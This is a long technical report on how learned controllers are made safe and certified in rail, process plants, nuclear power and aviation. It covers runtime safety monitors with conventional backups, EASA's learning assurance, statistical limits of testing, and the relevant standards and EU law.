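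Newer monitors take control from the advanced controller less often because they repeat the calculation during operation. When the machine is about to leave the known recoverable set, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could recover from the state ahead. If it could, the monitor enlarges the set and leaves the advanced controller in charge. If it couldn't, some versions try to repair the simple controller. For the train, the monitor could also measure how strong the brakes are, as Hitachi's fuzzy program did. But each refinement makes the monitor more complicated, and the argument for Simplex depends on keeping the monitor simple enough to verify.

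Frequent switching can also be harmful. If the train's monitor returned control as soon as the train was one metre inside the limit, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. Under F3269, designers should prevent this "chattering" and set an acceptable rate of false alarms. An easy remedy is to return control only once the train is well inside the limit. Brat and Pai suggest that a more critical function may justify more false alarms, which is reasonable if the backup is only slower or less comfortable.

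False alarms matter more when the backup can't do the advanced controller's job. In F-15 simulations of the most severe failures, when a pilot would have needed the network most, the floating limiter sometimes switched the network off almost as soon as it engaged. This happened partly because the simulations used preset stick movements. The engineers could overcome the problem with recorded inputs from human pilots, who compensated for the failure.

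A network trained with the monitor in place could learn to operate close to the limit and rely on the monitor to catch its mistakes. This would increase both the number of demands on the protection system and the rate at which dangerous commands get through. Developers can discourage this by penalising every takeover during training, and they can count takeovers in service to check that they occur no more often than assumed.

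### Nothing safe to switch to

Paul and colleagues' runway system performs a function that has no safe fallback. They classify both a wrong output and the loss of output as catastrophic, the former because the aircraft may steer off the runway. When a filter rejects a strange image, the network behind it gives no output. If all three filters do this at once, the system avoids a possible wrong output but produces none, which is also catastrophic.

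The usual reply is that the backup can be a working controller instead of a shutdown, as on the Boeing 777. For example, on a runway with an instrument landing system, a conventional autopilot can follow the radio signal that marks the centre line. The operator could allow a network that steers by camera to operate only on these runways, with the autopilot as its backup. This makes the network safer but much less useful, since an aircraft most needs to find the centre line by camera on runways without the signal.

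F3269 also allows a human pilot to be the backup. This works better in cruise, where the pilot may have minutes to react, than on a runway, where the pilot may have a second or two. The X-62A's safety pilots were test pilots who expected trouble, and an airline crew may be less ready for it.

Physical damage is harder to handle because engineers calculate the recoverable set for a working machine. NASA's F-15 could safely return to its conventional controller partly because its tail was not really broken, only held still by software. On an aircraft with real damage, the simple controller might no longer be able to recover from states that were safe before. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address this by adding a second monitor that estimates how far the aircraft's behaviour departs from the model, and a backup controller designed to tolerate larger differences. They show that this handles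 a class of physical failures as well as software ones, but it can't help if the aircraft is too damaged for any controller to fly.

### Where the design fits

Simplex suits a function if a few trustworthy measurements reveal danger early enough, and if a simple controller can then keep the machine safe.

| Function of the learned controller | Can a separate monitor detect danger? | Is there a safe fallback? | Does the design fit? |
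|---|---|---|---|
| Running a kiln or distillation plant | Yes, from pressure, temperature and gas sensors | Shutdown | Yes |
| Driving a train between stations | Yes, from speed and the track ahead, for collisions with other trains | Emergency brake | Yes |
| Choosing an efficient flight path | Yes, from altitude, speed and a terrain map | Conventional autopilot | Yes, within the conditions the autopilot can handle |
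| Controlling a damaged aircraft | Partly | Only if the damage is limited | For research flights, but not yet as a general solution |
| Steering on a runway by camera | Only with another source of guidance | Only with another source of guidance | On suitably equipped runways |
| Detecting people on a track | Only with a different kind of sensor | Emergency brake | Only as far as the second sensor catches the misses |

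The last function has an excellent fallback because a train can brake, but braking only helps if something detects the person. When a second sensor can't detect enough of the people the network misses, the developers have to show that the network itself rarely misses anyone, and a protection system can't provide that evidence.

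## Whether training data and tests can replace traced requirements

Developers who use a neural network to detect people on a railway track have to show that it rarely misses anyone. They can't trace its weights to written requirements, and they can't define a person precisely enough for a mathematical proof, so their evidence consists of labelled images, a record of the training, and test results. EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls the planned use of such evidence "learning assurance".

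### The steps of learning assurance

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets out learning assurance as a series of objectives for the applicant, meaning the company that wants approval. The paper is guidance that prepares for later rules. One of its worked examples is a camera system for landing, which EASA studied with the company Daedalean. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the steps would be roughly these:

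1. *Define the operational design domain.* The applicant lists the conditions in which the network has to work, such as distance from the runway, height of the sun, visibility and blur from vibration, and gives a range for each. The ranges can be narrower than those in which the aircraft flies, for example if the network performs badly in fog.
2. *Set requirements for the data.* These cover the accuracy of the images and labels, their origin, and how well they represent the domain.
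3. *Collect, label and separate the data.* The training set adjusts the weights, and the validation set helps developers choose between versions. The test set is for judging the result and shares no data with the other two.
4. *Train the network.* The applicant chooses the type of network and the training method in advance, records how the error fell, and shows that the training is reproducible.
5. *Bound the error on new data.* The applicant states how much worse the network could perform in service than in development, and checks this against the test set.
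6. *Test stability and robustness.* A stable network gives nearly the same answer when the input changes slightly, for instance through sensor noise. Robustness tests use snow, fog, images from outside the domain and inputs designed to mislead the network.
7. *Implement the network.* Engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers. The usual software standards apply to the resulting program.
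8. *Verify again.* Engineers repeat the tests on the converted network, then check that the test data really covered the domain.

Traceability is still required, but it applies to the data. The applicant must be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every step of cleaning and conversion. For the trained braking controller, this would show which recordings led to the figure of 1.96 metres, but not that the figure is right.

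The coverage of the data has to fill the gap, and it is hard to check. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Ten conditions, each split into ten ranges, give 10 billion boxes, most of which would stay empty. For the final performance check, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total. Each image covers 45 of these combinations, so a few hundred well-chosen images could cover them all. But the network might fail only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet runway and faded markings.

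### Changes since 2024 and the draft standard

EASA's later proposals mainly widen the scope of this guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

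The third version of the concept paper, a June 2026 draft, adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. It also covers "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation. EASA still emphasises data, and told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that nobody can separate a learned model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

The 2024 paper rules out networks that keep learning in service, like the one on NASA's F-15. For other networks, it sets objectives but often does not specify how to meet them. Werner and colleagues point out that regulators have no guidelines yet on which tools and methods applicants should use.

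The 2025 draft standard from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, numbered *ARP6983* in the United States and *ED-324* in Europe, is more detailed. Its first edition covers only frozen models, whose weights don't change in service, and only those trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer. It goes up to development assurance level (DAL) C and leaves out information security and human factors.

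The committee is behind schedule. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027. After publication, EASA and the FAA must each recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted route to approval.

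### Estimating the error on new data

A network can do well on its training images by memorising them and still fail on new ones. The difference between its error in development and its error in service is the generalisation gap. Applicants can't measure the gap in advance, so EASA asks for a bound: with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than a stated value. One classic bound is

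gap < √[ (d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the model is. It is the largest number of examples that a type of model can sort into two groups in every possible way. The rule "brake if the overshoot is more than z" has a VC dimension of 1. With a suitable z it can give either answer for a single overshoot, but with two different overshoots it can never brake for the smaller one and not for the larger.

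The bound is weak for neural networks. Each ACAS Xu collision avoidance network has about 13,000 weights. Even on the favourable assumption that its VC dimension is also 13,000, with a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees only that the error on new data is less than 26 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take more than 200 billion examples, compared with about 20 million for the one-number braking rule. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

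Researchers have instead proposed bounds based on the size of the weights. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so they tend to give better scores to networks that do worse on new data.

The alternative is to ignore the network's structure and rely on a large test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an error rate to within ε takes at most

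n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, that is 3.69/0.000002, or about 1.8 million, whether the network has two weights or 100 million. If the network makes no errors at all, a different calculation applies, and 3,000 samples are enough to show that its error rate is below 0.001.

The samples must be independent, which is difficult with video. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 1.8 million in 17 hours, but consecutive pictures are almost identical, and 17 hours at one airport may include only one kind of weather. The test set also becomes less reliable as evidence each time developers use it to improve the network. If they compared 1,000 versions on the same samples and kept the best, they would need about 5.3 million samples for the same guarantee. EASA therefore warns that a developer who changes the data or training after a disappointing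 test may need a new test set.

An error rate per image differs from a failure rate per hour. A network that checks the track ten times a second, with an error rate of 0.001, makes 36 errors an hour. Most may be harmless because the network gets the next image right. But if it misses a person in dark clothing once, it is likely to miss them in the following images too, so developers have to study errors across sequences of images.

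### Why testing cannot confirm very rare failures

The most critical functions require failure rates far lower than a test set could establish. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need to test the system for long enough that one with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. This requires T = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ, hours without a failure.

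| Aviation target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

If engineers see one failure and decide it was bad luck, the hours needed for the last row rise from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion. If they repair the fault, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, should start testing again.

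Two papers made this argument well known in 1993, both about ordinary software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing can't measure the reliability required of life-critical software in any practical amount of time. They added that running several independently written versions doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can measure whether the versions fail independently at the low failure rates required. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London concluded that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it about an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

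Simulation can supply many more hours, and the developers of ACAS X accumulated billions of them. If 10,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times normal speed, they complete 3 billion hours in about four months. These hours count as evidence only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as the real world does, and nobody can check this for situations that occur once in a billion hours.

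Based on the table, tests could provide most of the safety evidence for targets up to the one for major failures, but not for stricter targets. The first edition of ED-324 has about the same limit, since it only goes up to DAL C, which corresponds to major failures. SAE International and EUROCAE explain the limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology and don't mention this kind of calculation.

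### What process evidence adds

Under DO-178C, aviation authorities accept evidence about how the developers of an airliner's flight control software worked. The standard doesn't assign a failure rate to a program, and nobody tested the software for 3 billion hours.

Critics of learning assurance object that a well-run process doesn't make a network safe. The FAA has this concern about ED-324, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics of the finished model for which it expects applicants to write requirements:

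- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- the completeness of the data

DO-178C also rests on process, so supporters can argue that it would be unfair to demand direct proof of safety only from networks. They are right about the limits of testing, but they overlook that the two processes are supposed to achieve different things.

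For conventional software, a careful process gives people reason to believe that a program contains no dangerous fault at all. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby developed this idea in 2012 under the name "possible perfection". A rough way to combine the two kinds of evidence is

expected failure rate = chance that there is a dangerous fault × failure rate if there is one

Suppose 30,000 hours of testing have shown that any remaining fault causes failures at a rate below 10⁻⁴ an hour. If the process evidence leaves a 1% chance of a fault, the expected failure rate is about 10⁻⁶ an hour. To reach 10⁻⁹, the chance of a fault would have to be 1 in 100,000, and nobody can measure whether DO-178C achieves that. Approval at the highest level therefore depends on judgement, even for ordinary software. Decades of experience with aircraft whose manufacturers followed DO-178C or its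 earlier versions support that judgement.

A vision network can't benefit from the first factor. If it gets 1% of its test images wrong, the chance that it has a fault is 1. A good process can make the measured error rate more trustworthy, for example by keeping the test set separate, but it can't support a claim that the network has no faults. Learning assurance also doesn't have a long service record yet.

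If a network is small and has a complete specification, engineers may be able to prove that it always meets the specification. This proof would serve the same purpose as reviews and tracing do for ordinary code. The networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table come close to this case. EASA makes an exception for such networks and allows the whole test set to come from an accurate model instead of real measurements, so developers can generate as many test cases with correct answers as they like.

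### Random failures or design faults

Rail engineers have proposed a different way to fit networks into the existing standards. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the train maker Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the assessor TÜV Rheinland argue that many learned models are statistical models, like a straight line fitted to a set of points. The standards assign failure probabilities only to hardware and treat software errors as design faults. Braband and Schäbe would give a learned model a failure probability too, and count it against the same allowance as hardware failures.

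Their example is a program with a safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Calling a "left" object "right" is a dangerous error. SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.1 per demand, and they give half of this to the hardware and half to the program. They split the program's 0.05 into 0.025 for errors it would make even if its designers knew the true distribution of the measurements and 0.025 for the risk that the training sample was misleading.

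If the measurements of "left" objects follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, the program can meet its target with a threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If it has to learn the average and spread from examples, the threshold must rise to about 3.2 estimated standard deviations with 30 examples, or about 2.1 with 1,000. A higher threshold makes the program call more "right" objects "left", so a shortage of data reduces performance instead of safety. This is attractive, but it depends on knowing that the measurements follow a bell curve, which Braband and Schäbe acknowledge developers can't take for granted in practice.

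By contrast, the 2025 slides from the committee behind ED-324 describe a deployed model simply as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The Air Current, an aviation news service, likewise notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A deterministic network's failures still look random in service, because nobody can predict which pictures it will receive. In practice, assessors have to decide whether to accept a known error rate. Braband and Schäbe's approach requires developers to state this rate and subtract it from the allowance. ED-324 also allows for a known error rate, since its "correct" model only has to meet performance thresholds that permit some errors.

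A long service record can't easily replace the analysis. Braband and Schäbe cite a scheme that requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure comes from the 3/λ rule, where λ is the highest failure rate that SIL 4 permits, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times what the rule requires. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need 34 years to reach 300 million hours, and any change to the neural network could interrupt the count.

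Assessors would therefore have to examine the model itself, which Braband and Schäbe expect to be harder for more flexible models. They recommend restricting the types of model used in critical systems. They also challenge other researchers to train any classifier to separate two groups of points on a plane, then give a safety argument for it that meets a recognised standard and rests on assumptions people can check in practice. If nobody can do this for a classifier with only two inputs, they argue, at least some kinds of learned model should not be used in safety functions.

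They see only two options for developers who want to avoid such an assessment. Either the model's decisions must have no critical consequences, or a simpler system with the necessary SIL must check those decisions and block dangerous ones. Both options are forms of the placement explanation.

### Trials of the approach

EASA's research project MLEAP tested how well applicants could meet the objectives on data, generalisation and robustness. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, according to EASA. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tried methods on small practice data sets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks.

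| Task | Goal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | At most 10% of words wrong | Noise, accents and fast speech |
| Finding lightning marks and dents in images of aircraft | 95% accuracy | Finding a suitable measure of success |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu tables with a network | A complete match with the tables | Matching every entry |

Although the figures are goals rather than results, they show how far perception is from the rates that aviation requires of critical functions. If 10% of words are wrong, a ten-word instruction would contain one mistake on average. A person can correct many of these mistakes from context, and an inspector can look at an aircraft again, so the systems may be useful as aids.

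Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 sources and identified over 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors. The methods gave useful hints about tables of numbers and images, but not about speech. They found the results encouraging overall, but concluded that no single tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the output. An assessor can therefore get a definite answer about whether every requirement has a test, but only a reasoned opinion about whether the data are complete.

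From 2022 to 2024, the German rail project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on how to justify the safety of learned obstacle detection for driverless regional trains. In 2024, Marc Zeller and colleagues described one result, a process that combines network training with the safety work so that developers renew the safety evidence each time they retrain. Ronald Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens published a related method, with a driverless regional train as a worked example. Developers start from a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, such as unrepresentative data or sensitivity to small changes, and must provide measurable evidence that they have dealt with each one.

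Such a list helps assessors ask the right questions, but it can't show that nothing is missing. Systems without any learning can also have missing requirements, as in the Yokohama accident, where a driverless train set off backwards. Safe.trAIn was a research project and didn't put a driverless train into service.

### Approval projects for learned avionics

The most advanced approval project with published details is the Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA used an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant agree on how to handle something the rules don't cover. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a summary of the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The resulting agreement on how to show compliance applies to several equipment standards. The network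 received no concessions for being only part of a larger program.

This agreement settles what evidence Collins has to provide, but it does not certify the finished equipment. The project was also a favourable case for learning assurance, because the conventional algorithm that the network replaces can supply correct answers for training and testing. The function's DAL D corresponds to the target for minor failures. For that target, 3,000 failure-free hours would be enough, and a manufacturer can realistically complete them.

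In Europe, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in 2023, through special conditions written for each project. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. No authority is known to have announced one since. Ryan's report on EASA's AI conference in September 2026 was about draft rules and demonstrations. EASA had chosen ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems. One finalist helps crews compare their options in flight, and its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

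## Which functions regulators open to learned systems and what evidence they ask for

Regulators have first opened uses like the Collins Aerospace altitude network, which only advises a pilot and whose mistakes would have little effect on safety. How much further they go depends on the industry and on the kind of document that sets the limit. A law binds everyone it covers. A standard describes accepted practice, but a company may use a different method if it can justify it. Guidance explains what an authority expects from applicants, and a proposal has no force until the authority adopts it. As of late 2026, most of what regulators have written about learned systems is guidance or proposals.

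### Rail

The technical limits on machine learning in European rail come from EN 50716, the standard for railway software, rather than from law. The standard rates design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), with a single entry for AI and machine learning. For "basic integrity", the class below SIL 1, that entry is a dash, which means the standard makes no recommendation for or against them.

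The older standard for signalling software, EN 50128, rated AI "not recommended" at every safety integrity level from 1 to 4, although its entry covered only the use of AI to correct faults. EN 50716 widened the entry to include machine learning and appears to have kept the same rating at all four levels. According to iTeh Standards, the working group behind the April 2026 draft amendment considers the current provisions restrictive and sees potential for AI in "non-safety-critical areas".

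A company can still use a technique that is "not recommended" if the independent assessor accepts the company's written reasons. That acceptance is hard to get for a neural network, because CENELEC doubts that anyone can yet verify one.

Under these grades, two controllers that behave identically can need different evidence. At SIL 2, which is often sufficient for automatic driving, a hand-written fuzzy program like Sendai's could probably follow the usual route for software, while a network that computed the same commands would need the special justification. But if the safety analysis found that train protection catches every dangerous error the driving program makes, the program might need only basic integrity, and at that level the standard doesn't discourage either version.

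The working group left the grades unchanged because standards for checking AI in safety-critical fields are at an early stage. With no mature standard to refer to, it doesn't think it can relax the provisions yet. Any change to the grades would have to wait for a later revision.

The amendment would do more for AI that helps engineers write software. It explains that the grades apply to functions that run on the railway, and not directly to support tools or to producing source code. A language model could therefore draft code for a SIL 4 signalling program, as long as the developers meet the standard's requirements for tools and verify the code like any other. They should also record which version of the model they used, since a cloud service may change or disappear. EASA proposes a similar principle for aviation, where a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently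 verifies its output. Both regimes more readily allow a learned system to write rules than to make the decisions itself.

### Process plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has an entry on AI that covers only fault correction. The software part of the 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for software architecture. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. An accompanying description presents it as a flexible way for a system to forecast faults and respond to them, using rules that engineers could derive from the specification and check against it.

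That description fits an expert system better than a neural network. The entry therefore discouraged a kind of AI whose rules people could read, which suggests that readability wasn't enough for approval. It also doesn't literally cover a network that controls when a valve closes based on pressure sensor readings, because the network isn't correcting faults.

A company gains little from this narrow reading, because even if the AI entry doesn't apply, the rest of the standard does, including its requirements for a software specification, traceability and tests of each module. Lundteigen's conclusion that the current edition doesn't permit AI is stricter than the wording of the entry, but for most networks it is true in practice. If the entry does apply, the developers have to explain their choice during safety planning and agree on it with the assessor, much as in rail.

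Plant engineers also face these demands under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. It lets them program a safety controller in restricted languages, such as function blocks, but requires them to follow IEC 61508 for software written in a general-purpose language.

A third edition of IEC 61508 has been in preparation for several years. Meanwhile, ISO and IEC have dealt with AI in separate documents. The first, ISO/IEC TR 5469, came out in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements and nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

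- *Class I:* developers can build and review it with existing safety standards.
- *Class II:* existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify the properties it needs and other methods of showing that it has them.
- *Class III:* nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of properties and methods.

The two-unit braking network could be in Class I, since an engineer can work out everything it does. The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks fit Class II, because researchers can prove some of their properties with methods that the older standards don't include. A camera network that detects people on a track might be in Class II or III, depending on whether an assessor accepts its test data as evidence.

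The report also sorts AI by how engineers use it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that closes a pipeline's safety valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for signs of wear in the valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model that drafts test cases |
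| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A kiln controller whose mistakes trigger the shutdown system |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A network that schedules deliveries of fuel |

This classification considers the type of technology separately from where it is used, so it combines two explanations for why learned controllers struggle, their placement and the lack of methods for them. A Class III network is no problem at usage level D, but the report describes no way to use one at A1.

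ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025. Once published, it would give assessors stated requirements to check a network against, though a technical specification has less standing than an international standard.

Ordinary control is much more open to learned systems. IEC 61511 doesn't certify the controller that runs the plant, but unless engineers built it to the standard, they may not assume that it causes dangerous situations less often than about once in 11 years (10⁻⁵ per hour). The same limit applies to PID, fuzzy and neural controllers.

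Suppose a plant owner accepts one accident of a certain kind in 10,000 years. If the controller causes a dangerous situation once in 11 years, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail on about 11 in every 10,000 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the developers of a learned controller can show only that it causes one less than once in two years, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail on just 2 in 10,000, which requires SIL 3. The owner can make up for weak evidence about the network by buying a better shutdown system, as long as that system is independent of the network.

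### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have not banned learned systems outright or set out an approved route for them. In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The advice is not a standard, and none of the three regulators has to approve a system that follows it.

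In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) mostly sets goals instead of prescribing methods. For software in safety systems, it expects two kinds of evidence. The first is "production excellence", which means that the developers followed suitable standards throughout and corrected any shortcomings. The second is independent confidence-building, in which other people examine and test the finished system. A trained network could do well in this independent assessment and still fail on production excellence, because no established nuclear standard describes how to develop such a network well.

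The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a strategic plan for AI in 2023. The plan distinguishes AI that gives people insight, AI that collaborates with them, AI that operates under supervision and fully autonomous AI. It prepares the agency to review applications but sets no criteria for approving them. The binding rules are older and apply to any technology. One requires a reactor's protection system to be separate enough from its control systems that it still works properly after a control component fails. Under this rule, a learned controller could operate alongside a separate conventional protection system, as the fuzzy controller did at the BR1 research reactor, but the rule does not make a learned protection system easier to approve.

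### Aviation: EASA's ceiling

EASA sets the clearest limit on learned systems by initially refusing to accept them at development assurance level (DAL) A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA explains that it has little experience with the guidance and that nobody has yet worked out how applicants at the highest levels could meet several difficult objectives.

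EASA sets a stricter limit for air traffic software on the ground than for airborne software. Air traffic software is rated on two separate scales, and on both EASA excludes learned components at the level it matches to DAL C. A learned component at that level of criticality could therefore be acceptable in a cockpit but not in a control centre. EASA doesn't explain the difference.

EASA also doesn't let manufacturers get around the ceiling by splitting a level B task between two level C networks. The usual aviation rules sometimes allow two independent level C items to perform a level B function together, but EASA doesn't allow such reductions inside a learned component. This precaution is sensible because networks trained on similar data tend to fail in similar conditions.

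EASA uses a separate scale for how much authority the AI has. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the person is at a distance or absent. A function with little authority could still be safety-critical, such as a display that is the pilot's only source for some information.

Within these limits, the applicant needs a safety assessment, learning assurance, and explanations suited to the system's users. EASA also wants evidence after approval, so applicants have to decide in advance which data the system will record in service and set thresholds that show when a design assumption no longer holds.

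If an applicant can't meet all the objectives on learning assurance or explainability, EASA may accept a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. But the monitor can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. For the more distant future, EASA mentions "licensing" an AI agent, much as pilots are licensed.

### What the newer EASA proposals would change

EASA's November 2025 proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirmed that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and, like the 2024 guidance, rules out learning in service. Developers can retrain a system offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

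The proposed ceiling may be higher than the 2024 one. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, lists the exclusions as systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that learn online, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools without an independent human check. It lists the available assurance levels as AL2 to AL6. In EASA's 2024 guidance, AL2 corresponded to DAL B. If the numbering still means the same, the proposal would allow learned systems in functions whose failure would be hazardous but not catastrophic. EASA's own short description doesn't confirm this or rule it out, so an applicant with a DAL B function can't yet rely on it.

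The June 2026 draft of the concept paper proposes "delegated oversight" for Level 3 systems that no person watches. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes this as monitoring by an independent system. The draft would also let developers use experience from "shadow operations", where a system runs alongside the real operation to collect data.

The proposal's most significant change may be "net safety benefit". Regulators have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents that it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI system that is shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. A board at EASA would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum.

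Moving from level C to level D would save a developer a good deal of work, because level D doesn't require testers to measure structural coverage for conventional software. Moving from B to C could matter more, because it might bring a function under the 2024 ceiling. It is unclear whether EASA intends this.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It warned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority. Its members have jobs at stake, but its concern about responsibility doesn't depend on that. In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035.

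### The FAA's position

The FAA has set no comparable ceiling. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the agency plans to start with low-risk uses and build on experience. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Manufacturers can assure a particular version of learned AI before it enters service, while learning AI would need some form of continuing assurance. The FAA also warns developers against treating AI as if it were a person, since responsibility has to stay with people and companies.

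The roadmap relies on the "safety continuum", a long-standing FAA principle that lets the required rigour vary with the kind of aircraft and its use. A small private aircraft doesn't have to meet the same targets as an airliner. A learned system could therefore enter service first on small aircraft, where even a modest improvement on what the pilot can do unaided might prevent accidents.

An issue paper like the one for the Collins network can fit a function closely, but other companies can't rely on it as a general rule. Under EASA's approach, a company learns much earlier which projects have no chance of approval.

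Neither agency has a finished route to certification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that both have issued only initial guidance.

### How EU law applies

Two EU laws apply across industries. One is the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, which replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines in factories and process plants, but generally not trains, aircraft or machinery built for nuclear use. Under the regulation, an independent body must always assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". Manufacturers of many other machines may assess conformity themselves.

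The regulation therefore allows a learned safety function on a machine, subject to outside scrutiny. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions. The term "self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers a controller that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether the term covers a frozen network, whose behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. A cautious manufacturer would go to an independent body for assessment in either case.

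The AI Act of 2024 affects the three industries differently. It classifies certain uses as high-risk and requires for these uses risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In aviation and rail, the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes rules under each industry's existing laws, but they don't apply directly to manufacturers. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to this duty. Rail has no known comparable AI rules.

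In the process industries, more of the Act can apply directly. Under the 2024 text, an AI safety component in machinery or pressure equipment is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment. The Act also lists safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. It describes these as systems that protect people or infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A neural network that only optimises the pumps may therefore not count as a safety component.

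An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay doesn't suspend older safety law, so a plant owner still has to show that a learned safety component is safe.

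Squire Patton Boggs' *Aerospace Industry* explains that the Act does not cover military systems unless someone also uses them for civilian purposes. A military aircraft flown by learned controllers, like the X-62A, could therefore fly in Europe without meeting the Act's requirements, but a civilian version could not.

### The functions side by side

The table compares four kinds of function. "Ordinary control" means control whose failure can cause only financial loss or discomfort. "Control behind protection" means control whose failure could cause an accident if the protection also failed. The aviation column uses EASA's 2024 ceiling.

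| Function | Rail in Europe | Process plants | Aviation in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | Open at basic integrity, with tests and ordinary software quality | Open; the owner decides, usually after a trial | Open up to DAL C, with learning assurance and explanations for the user |
| Ordinary control | Open at basic integrity | Open; the owner decides, usually after a trial | Open, with less evidence at lower levels |
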